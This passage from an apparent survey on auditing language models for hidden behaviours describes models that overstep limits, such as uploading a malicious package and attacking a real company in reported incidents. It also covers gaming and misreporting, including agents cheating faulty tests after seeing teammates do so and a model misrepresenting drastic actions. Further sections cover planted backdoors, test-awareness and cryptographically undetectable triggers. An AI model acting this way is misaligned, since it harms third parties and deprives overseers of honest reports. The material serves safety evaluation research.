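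Single tokens are also too small a unit to search over. Suppose an agent's behaviour depends on whether a server belongs to a real company. The company's name may appear in the instructions, a configuration file and dozens of tool results, so changing it in just one place creates a contradiction. Other important changes, such as making the task impossible or adding a colleague who cheats, require changing whole documents and events. A language model can propose such a change in a single step, while a search over tokens would have to pass through thousands of incoherent versions.

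### Bad contexts and jailbreaks

The bad-contexts problem of Irving and colleagues is a version of this search. They start with a context A in which the agent behaves well, and assume that the agent in some sense "knows" of a related bad context B, so an honest agent could tell us what B is. They consider this easier than getting a model to reveal everything it knows, because anyone can check a proposed B. They concede that a model might know that a bad context exists without being able to construct one, but they expect that solving the cases where it can construct one would remove much of the risk.

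They suggested first looking for a direction in the activations that makes the agent misbehave. Real texts that activate this direction might have little to do with context A, so the next step would be to start from A and optimize the text to activate the direction, as EPO does for neurons.

A commenter on their post objected that enough optimization can make a language model say almost anything. The commenter cited an experiment in which controlling the embedding vector at a single position dictated about 124 output tokens half the time. If every model has some contexts that make it behave badly, finding one may reveal only a jailbreak, not how the model tends to behave. The objection is weaker when the search is restricted to text, because real tokens give an attacker less control than free vectors do. It still applies, though, because Cherepanova and Zou's gibberish prompts often produced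 ordinary sentences, and most harmful output consists of ordinary sentences.

Irving and colleagues agreed that this is a problem, but replied that we can still meaningfully ask whether a model would behave badly on inputs that nobody designed to break it. The discussion produced several ideas for defining such behaviour.

The commenter proposed looking at the outputs. Every possible context is red if the model does something bad there, blue if it does something good, and grey otherwise. A model may return to blue or grey after a single bad output. The dangerous case is a model whose bad actions keep leading to red contexts, as when it carries out a plan. Irving and colleagues thought this might be part of the answer, but pointed out that a strong jailbreak could also push a model without bad intentions into a long series of bad actions. They suggested combining the proposal with a condition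 on the inputs.

Another suggestion is to allow only inputs to which a language model assigns high probability. This would exclude GCG's gibberish, but not a fluent story that leads a model to misbehave. It would also exclude a random password that triggers a backdoor, even though the backdoor is a genuine hidden behaviour.

Without an agreed definition, an auditor can at least run other models in the same environment. Anthropic simulated an exercise that a model could complete only by attacking Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and datasets. None of the eight production models attacked it, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs. The environment evidently did not force this behaviour on every model. Such comparisons aren't conclusive in general, since some jailbreaks also work on only one model.

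### How auditing agents search

Researchers increasingly leave this search to another language model, called an auditing agent. When Anthropic released its open-source auditing tool Petri in October 2025, it gave the reason that people could no longer test the growing range of behaviours by hand. The investigator models described earlier write single prompts, whereas an auditing agent typically

1. proposes a scenario in which the suspected behaviour could appear,
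2. writes the target model's instructions and the user's first message,
3. plays the user and makes up the results of the target's tool calls,
4. reads each response and decides what to try next,
5. passes the transcript to a judge, whose scores help to revise the scenario.

*From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, a 2026 paper, writes the first step as a function,

(s₀, A) ← G(d, m),

where d is a subject area, m is the type of misbehaviour (loyalty or self-preservation), s₀ is the starting situation and A is the set of actions open to the agent. Another model rates the intensity of the conflict in each draft, and the generator rewrites the draft in response. This costs much less than a rollout, but it optimizes a model's opinion of the story, so the result can be a tense story that has no effect on the target.

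The loop is black-box optimization in which a language model proposes the changes. The search can make large, coherent changes to a situation, but it tries only situations that come from the auditor or its instructions.

### Petri and Bloom

A Petri audit starts from a seed, a short description of a situation to explore. The auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try something else, or write the first words of the target's response. Meridian Labs' current documentation, *Inspect Petri*, lists more than 170 built-in seeds.

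People still do much of the revising. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) recommends drafting rough seeds, trying them on a few models, reading the transcripts and rewriting the seeds wherever the auditor went wrong. It suggests including older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily, to help show whether a seed can elicit anything. In the main evaluation, two auditors each ran 181 seeds on every target, and three judges scored each of the target's 362 transcripts. Grok 4 repeatedly took drastic actions nobody had requested, then misrepresented them when questioned.

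In May 2026 Anthropic released Petri 3.0, which separates the auditor and the target into components that users can change independently. The company handed further development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds AI evaluation tools, so that the results would not depend on any AI developer.

Petri explores many behaviours, while Bloom, another open-source tool from Anthropic, measures one behaviour that the researcher has already chosen. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages. One agent studies the description of the behaviour, a second invents scenarios, a third runs them while simulating the user and tools, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of rollouts that score at least 7. Petri 3.0 integrates Bloom, so an auditor can find a behaviour with Petri and measure it with Bloom.

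To check that Bloom measures what it should, Gupta and colleagues instructed models to show ten odd behaviours and compared them with the same models without the instructions. Bloom clearly separated the two in nine cases. The exception was self-promotion, which the models showed about as often without the instructions. The best judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts.

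The elicitation rate also depends on the auditor, the model that runs the scenarios, so a low rate can reflect a poor auditor. With most auditors, a model instructed to become more and more peppy differed from the ordinary model by about 6 points, but with GPT-5 it differed by only 1.

### AuditBench: 56 models with known secrets

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, so they could find out which tools help an auditing agent.

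Some of these appear in many ordinary conversations. The models flatter users, promote themselves, encourage emotional attachment, agree with users who are wrong, grow peppier as the conversation continues, or defend the dignity of inanimate objects. Others need a particular situation:

- withholding information from users who might harm animals
- giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback
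- favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions
- criticizing specific laws that regulate AI
- inventing citations about AI safety
- writing the expected test answers into code for impossible problems
- adding exploitable flaws to reward functions
- hiding messages about AI welfare in what the model takes to be synthetic data

Sheshadri and colleagues taught models each of 14 behaviours, using either conversations that demonstrate the behaviour or 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either only examples of answers with the confession removed or a method called KTO, which also trained the model against the original confessions. Using all four combinations for each behaviour gave 56 models.

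The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. The table shows success rates over all 56 models.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| User sampling, scaffolded | 53.2% |
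| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion has the model continue raw text outside the chat format. User sampling has it write the user's next message, and prefilling forces the first words of its answer. In the scaffolded versions, a second model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs and runs them all at once. These tools helped the investigator greatly only when it did not have to write the inputs itself.

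The gains came mostly from the models trained on documents. On these, scaffolded text completion succeeded 86.6% of the time with the weaker training against confession and 82.6% with KTO. Its overall success rate was 58.0%, which implies a rate of only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. Text completion probably works better on the models trained on documents because they learned their behaviour from raw documents, and it gets them to write similar ones. On the hardest group, trained on conversations and then with KTO, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

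The white-box tools were two kinds of steering vector, SAE latents, predictions read from a middle layer, and activation oracles, which are models trained to describe activations in words. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, but lowered it by more than 3 percentage points on both groups trained with KTO. Still, they made a large difference in individual cases. For one model that opposed AI regulation, ordinary chat found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs, SAE latents in 8 and activation oracles in 14.

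Useful evidence didn't always lead to the right guess. In two thirds of the runs that offered unscaffolded text completion, the investigator never used it. Investigators who read the Petri summaries questioned the model about a third as often, and half of them asked about ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. In one case, SAE latents pointed to the format of programming-contest problems, but the investigator asked general coding questions and missed the model's habit of writing test answers into its code.

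Sheshadri and colleagues tested the first version of Petri with its default seeds, which mostly concern sabotage in high-stakes situations, so their result may not apply to the current version. Even so, Petri helped find models that deferred to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone. A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 might also use the other tools better. But Sheshadri and colleagues caution that behaviours added by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training.

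### The cost of comparing environments

A search has to decide which of two environments is worse, and this is expensive when misbehaviour is rare. If the true rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of rollouts needed in each environment is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The factor 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when the rates are equal. For rates of 1% and 2%, n is 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001, or about 2,300.

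| Rates of misbehaviour | Rollouts in each environment |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |

Far fewer rollouts are needed to see the behaviour at least once. If it occurs in 1% of rollouts, 299 give a 95% chance of seeing it. But GCG compares 512 candidates at every step, and comparing 512 environments at 2,300 rollouts each would take about 1.2 million rollouts. The runs in Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents each lasted 10 to 34 hours.

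With fewer rollouts, the search mostly selects environments that scored high by chance. Suppose an auditor runs 100 rollouts in each of 50 environments, and the true rate of the behaviour is 1% in all of them. There is a 60% chance that at least one environment will show the behaviour four or more times, giving a measured rate at least four times the true one. The auditor should therefore measure the highest-scoring environment again with new rollouts.

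Scoring each rollout on a graded scale, instead of recording only whether sabotage occurred, can reduce the number of rollouts needed to compare environments. If the average scores in two environments differ by a fifth of a standard deviation, about 400 rollouts in each are enough to detect the difference. Graded scores help only if mild signs, such as considering sabotage and rejecting it, become more common in the same environments as sabotage itself.

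Keeping everything else the same also helps. Petri's auditor fills in most of a scenario during the run, so two runs of one seed can differ in many details. *SchemeArena* (2026) instead divides scenarios into separate factors and has GPT-4o simulate the tools in every setting, so the choice of simulator can't explain a difference between settings. If a study varies several factors independently, each rollout provides evidence about all of them. A behaviour that needs two factors at once is harder to find this way, for the same reason that a two-token password is harder to find.

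### When tests look real and reality looks like a test

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Petri 2.0 distinguishes clues that the test needs, such as giving the model unusual authority, from avoidable ones, such as inconsistent tool results or an obviously planted opportunity to misbehave. Removing the first kind would defeat the purpose of the test. Petri 2.0 therefore has a classifier check each of the auditor's messages and ask for a rewrite if the message seems implausible.

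With this classifier and more carefully written seeds, Claude models said they were in a test less often, by a median of 47.3% in relative terms. The classifier alone produced a 37.2% drop, and the new seeds alone 21.7%. A model can also recognize a test without saying so, and Anthropic has not directly measured how much that changed. Several models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, probably, according to Anthropic, because the opportunities were now subtler and came later, so some models missed them.

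Another approach is to use real components. Anthropic gave Petri's auditor a library of system prompts (the standing instructions a deployed model receives), tool definitions and code from real use. Dish, an add-on to Petri, runs the target inside the actual software that turns it into a coding agent. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* lists Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI as supported. The software supplies the real system prompt and tools, which leaves fewer invented details for the target to notice.

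Anthropic's incidents involved the opposite mistake. In each, a Claude model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information as part of a hacking exercise. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated.

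The model could recognise evidence that the systems were real. When Anthropic showed each tool result from the run to separate copies of Mythos 5, the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. But in the original run, the model's reasoning clearly identified incoming evidence as real for only about 1% of its actions.

To find out which clues mattered, Anthropic edited the transcripts and reran the models from chosen points. This is a small search over environments, changing one detail at a time. When Anthropic added stronger evidence that the target was real just before Mythos 5 committed to the upload, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model still went ahead about 45% of the time, as before. Stating explicitly that the host was live on the public internet stopped the original upload plan every time, though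 in 22% of runs the model looked for a simulated way to do it.

Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as the fictional target's in the exercise. The table shows how often the model acted against the company after different edits.

| Addition to the transcript | Acted against the company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
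| Notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

The model already had the information that the company was real, but not that it lacked permission. After the notice, most of the remaining actions were harmless, such as reading public pages. These experiments start partway through a run, so some of the behaviour may be a continuation of earlier actions.

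Anthropic then used its internal version of Petri to simulate a similar exercise from the beginning. Across 150 runs, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82%, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. By the formula above, telling 31% from 33% would take about 8,500 runs of each model, so these results don't show which of the two newer models is safer. Anthropic adds that a fixed environment would probably produce lower rates, because the auditor tries to elicit bad behaviour.

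In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had correctly written that at least part of the situation was fake. Recognizing a test can therefore make a model look worse as well as better. These simulations can't show what the models would do if they believed the same situation was real.

Looking real to the model and being likely in practice are separate requirements for a test scenario. A hacking exercise with no solution and an accidental internet connection seemed so unlikely that Anthropic had never tested one before release. One occurred anyway, and the real internet did not look real to Mythos 5.

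### When the trigger is an event

The triggers in the previous section were strings or topics, but an agent's behaviour can also depend on events during its work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code to get around the tests, and to stop and report any problem they could not solve. Most experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

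When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. After seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

This is partly because the agents see a method that works, but the label on the cheat also matters. Adding one line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalized the teammate reduced copying from 96% to 68%. By the formula above, about 26 agents in each condition would be enough to detect a difference of this size, so an auditor who thinks of a trigger this strong can confirm it with few agents.

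The models behaved this way without being attacked. When teams started with an empty record, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. The sentence is ordinary, so this case is much closer than a jailbreak to what Irving and colleagues mean by a bad context.

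The event can also happen well before the behaviour. Agents moved on to a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had not. An auditor who looked only at the second problem would find nothing to explain the difference.

Claude Opus 5.5 did not respond to this trigger, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. In one comparison, agents copied cheats in 48 of 84 cases when other agents had really written them, but in only 11 of 84 when the experimenters had made them up. An auditor that invented the teammate's code could therefore have greatly underestimated the trigger's strength.

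## What it means when a search finds nothing

When a search fails to produce a suspected behaviour, the failure alone doesn't show why. There may be no input that produces the behaviour. There may be one that the search missed, as EPO and GCG usually missed one-token passwords. Or there may be one that no method could find in a reasonable time.

Testing every possible input would show whether any of them causes the behaviour, but this is feasible only for very small sets, such as all single tokens. For longer inputs, an auditor has to judge how good the search was, or estimate the behaviour's frequency without finding an input that causes it.

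### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some triggers cannot be found by any feasible search. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier is accurate, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it alter a few details of any application so that the classifier approves it.

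The trigger works like a digital signature. Only someone with the secret key can feasibly sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The backdoored classifier treats one part of its input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the output the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly as it did before.

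According to the theorem, an attacker can add such a backdoor to any classifier, provided that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm, including gradient-based search, can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ. Being able to read the weights doesn't help, because they contain only the public key.

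Someone who reads the weights might still notice that the classifier checks signatures, so Goldwasser and colleagues also designed backdoors for two kinds of network with a single hidden layer. No efficient algorithm can tell these backdoored networks from clean ones, even with the weights and the training data. The attacker only has to tamper with the random numbers used in training. But the trigger is the same secret change to every input, so anyone who sees one altered input next to the original can copy it.

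| Backdoor | What an auditor can't do efficiently | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check, any classifier | Find an input that triggers it | One-way functions exist |
| One hidden layer, cosine units | Tell the network from a clean one | Problems on arbitrary lattices are hard |
| One hidden layer, ReLU units | Tell the network from a clean one | Finding a hidden cluster in a random graph is hard |

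A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and a typical hard problem is to find a very short step from one point to another. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain problems on lattices with extra structure. In "Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography", the Cryptography Incident Review Group (November 2026) expects the attack to improve. The published result doesn't directly affect the cosine backdoor, which relies on arbitrary lattices. A separate draft from August 2026 claims a fast quantum algorithm for lattices in general. If that claim holds up, the proof that the cosine backdoor is undetectable would no longer hold against auditors with large quantum computers. The other two backdoors don't depend on lattices. An attacker could build the signatures from lattice problems, but any other one-way function would also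 work.

Further training may not remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to rewrite any network so that it computes the same outputs but gradient descent leaves its weights unchanged.

### When a defender can recognize the trigger

Since finding a trigger in advance can be impossible, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied an easier task, which is to recognize the trigger when it arrives. They describe it as a game:

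1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a normal function f from some class of functions.
2. A random draw from the distribution determines the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

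The random draw is essential. If the attacker could choose the trigger, it would be too easy to make the two cases look alike.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's chance of losing is within a constant factor of dε, where ε is the fraction of inputs on which f* differs from f, and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. If d is 1,000 and f* differs from f on one input in a million, dε is 0.001 and the defender nearly always wins. If f* differs on one input in 1,000, dε is 1 and the defender may do no better than guessing.

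To win, the defender runs the suspect function on a small random sample of inputs and learns a new function from the results. A sample this small usually misses the inputs on which f* differs from f, so the new function doesn't learn the backdoor. The defender repeats this many times and rejects the input being checked if most of the new functions give a different output for it than the suspect function does.

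This strategy is efficient whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples. But learning isn't always necessary. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input, and a random input of independent bits has only about a one in a million chance of following a particular path of 20 tests. The defender can therefore reject inputs that lead to unusually long paths.

No efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small logic circuits. The proof assumes one-way functions and a method of scrambling programs so thoroughly that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled one came from. Under these assumptions, the defender can hardly do better than guess, even when given the trigger. Neural networks can compute such circuits, so no efficient defence works for every network. But the proof doesn't show that ordinary training produces networks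 this hard to defend.

### Planted backdoors and behaviours that arise in training

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well when its inputs suggest it is in training and badly when they don't. Backdoored and deceptively aligned models are both almost indistinguishable from a well-behaved model on ordinary training inputs.

The analogy is weakest where it concerns the attacker, because nobody chooses the trigger of a behaviour that arises in training. The trigger depends on the training data and the model's architecture, so it isn't random either. A defence that learns a new function could therefore fail, because the new function might acquire the same bad behaviour. Christiano and colleagues have more hope for defences that examine how the model computes its answer, as the path-length check does for decision trees.

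They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their cryptographic construction, but find it more plausible that a trained model would be hard to read in a looser sense. The developer also has information that the buyer of a backdoored model lacks. In the talk *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, Hilton points out that the defender could win even the hard version of the game with the attacker's secret key, and suggests looking at the training data and at the model during training to see when a backdoor appears.

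Perfectly hidden triggers that arise by accident are also less worrying because a valid cryptographic signature practically never occurs by chance, so training is unlikely to connect a behaviour to one. An accidental behaviour is harmful only if its trigger occurs in use, and random testing has some chance of finding such a trigger. Agents may be an exception, because real software updates and messages carry signatures that an auditor can't forge. An agent able to check them could behave differently in the real world than in any simulation.

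### What random testing can rule out

Suppose an auditor runs n independent trials, drawn at random from the situations in which people will use the model, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn),

which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

After 10,000 clean trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03%. At that rate, a million uses would produce 300 failures. If the true rate were one in 100,000, the auditor would see no failures in 10,000 trials about 90% of the time, and a million uses would still produce about ten failures. To show that a million uses would produce fewer than one failure on average, the auditor would need about three million clean trials. The calculation also assumes that the judge notices every failure.

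A failed optimization gives no such limit, however many inputs it tests, because those inputs are not a random sample. One run of EPO tests 76,800 prompts, but most are small variations on one another, and each depends on the scores of earlier ones. Dividing 3 by 76,800 gives about 0.004%, but this isn't a limit on how often the behaviour occurs in any set of prompts that people would type. The whole run may have stayed in a part of the input space where the behaviour never occurs.

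### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

It is sometimes possible to estimate a rate well below 3/n. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested four ways to do this. Two use importance sampling, the method behind Uesato and colleagues' estimates of how often agents fail. It draws inputs from a distribution q that favours the rare output and then corrects for the difference from the real distribution p:

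P(output t) = E over x from q of [(p(x)/q(x)) · 1(M(x) = t)].

The last factor is 1 if the model M gives output t for input x, and 0 otherwise. For example, suppose only one input produces the output, and it has a probability of one in a million under p and one in ten under q. It appears in a tenth of the samples, and each appearance counts as 1/100,000. The average is one in a million, which matches the input's probability under p.

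One of these methods uses gradients to adjust the token probabilities at each position separately. The other takes a random walk through complete inputs, proposing token swaps much as GCG does.

The remaining two methods run the model on ordinary inputs and extrapolate from its activations or logits, rather than searching for inputs that produce the output. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits each final activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent, which turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The other, simpler method fits a bell curve to the gaps between the target token's logit and the highest logit.

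Wu and Hilton tested the methods on models with one, two and four layers, using eight distributions of random tokens, such as Spanish words or pieces of Python code. They chose target outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, as measured on 4.3 billion random inputs. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times. Both importance sampling methods did better than QLD, and fitting a bell curve was barely better than always guessing the same number. Adjusting each token separately worked best on the smaller models and the random walk worked best on the larger ones, probably because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models.

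Like any other search, importance sampling can fail to find an input that produces the output, and its estimate is then zero. In principle, an output's probability can still be estimated when no search can find an input that produces it. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the outputs as random gives a good estimate of that output's probability, 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

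Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the test in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and found that the importance sampling estimates often fell to zero for the rarest outputs. This had mattered less in the original comparison because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which an auditor wouldn't know. QLD didn't produce zeros but tended to overestimate probabilities, especially for the rarest outputs.

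Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If a tenth of the samples pass each of six increasingly strict thresholds, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Their estimates were less biased than QLD's but varied more from token to token. QLD's overestimates are an advantage when underestimating a danger would be much worse than overestimating it. Parulekar and Liu's method searches over activations, and some of those it finds may not correspond to any text, as with soft prompts. Parulekar and Liu describe the estimates as evidence to combine with other tests, not as a guarantee.

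These experiments used tiny models and single-token outputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) avoids sampling altogether, but for networks with random weights instead of trained ones. For large language models, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* uses a similar series of thresholds to estimate how often models write excessively long or repetitive answers. The method needs as few as 200 evaluations, but its estimates apply to artificial prompts, not to real use.

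Models also choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that seems safe may produce a harmful answer on another attempt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. When the model always chose the most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

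Angell and colleagues then used importance sampling with a version of the model that they had steered towards harmful answers, which gave similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The estimates changed greatly with the wording. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million, but it rose to 19% when another model reworded the request. A low estimate for one prompt is therefore poor evidence about similar prompts. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model and puts more of its sampling effort into partly written answers that seem likely to lead to the rare event.

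### Forecasting from a smaller sample

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict how dangerous the worst of many future prompts will be. For each prompt in a small sample, they measure the probability p that it produces the behaviour, then convert it to the score

ψ = −log(−log p).

Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually high or low values, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above a value ψ is roughly a straight line, aψ + b. Fitting this line to the ten highest scores and extending it gives an estimate of the score that one prompt in n exceeds, −(log n + b)/a.

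For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has a p of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 1%. Then −log p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, shrinking by a factor of 1.5 with each tenfold increase in n. The line predicts that one prompt in 10,000 will reach 4.6%, one in 100,000 13%, and one in a million 26%.

Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests for dangerous chemical and biological information to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 such requests. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes much less compute than sampling and judging complete answers. The models are now old, and Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when people's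 prompts change after the sample is taken.

Angell and colleagues tested forecasts that counted any harmful answer, rather than one fixed sentence. They used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the highest risks among the rest, and the predictions were accurate. But the rest contained only about twice as many requests as the sample, so the test gives little evidence about forecasts for much larger sets.

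*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) identifies two assumptions behind the method of Jones and colleagues. The line has to stay straight, and the sample has to include the kinds of task that will score highest in use. In one of its tests on natural prompts, the highest scores in use were above the line. A backdoor violates the second assumption completely. If no prompt in the sample contains the password, you can't tell from the scores that another prompt would produce the behaviour every time.

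### What an auditor may claim

After a failed search, an auditor can report that a particular method found no input that produced the behaviour, within a stated budget and set of permitted inputs. How strongly this suggests that no such input exists depends on how often the method finds one when it does exist. The best way to measure that is to try the method first on models with planted behaviours, such as those in AuditBench.

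Suppose the auditor initially thinks there is a probability π that the model has the behaviour, and the method finds planted behaviours of this kind a fraction s of the time. If the search fails, the probability becomes

π(1 − s)/(1 − πs).

If π = 10% and s = 5%, which is about EPO's success rate on one-token passwords, finding nothing lowers the probability only from 10% to 9.5%. If s = 58%, the success rate of the best tool in AuditBench, the probability falls to 4.5%. If s = 95%, it falls to 0.6%.

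The planted behaviours need to resemble the suspected one. AuditBench's best tool worked mainly on models trained on documents, so its average could be misleading for other models. A small test also leaves s uncertain. A method that finds all 20 planted behaviours could still miss about 14% of similar ones, by the same reasoning as the 3/n limit.

If random trials resemble actual use, they support a separate claim about how often the behaviour occurs in that use. Both results are worth reporting because random trials miss rare triggers, and optimization can miss a behaviour by searching over the wrong kind of input, as Jones and colleagues point out. Neither method can rule out a backdoor like the one based on signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that users have to accept that risk if an untrusted party trained the model. They suggest reducing it by having the trainer prove that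 it followed the agreed procedure, including how it generated its random numbers.
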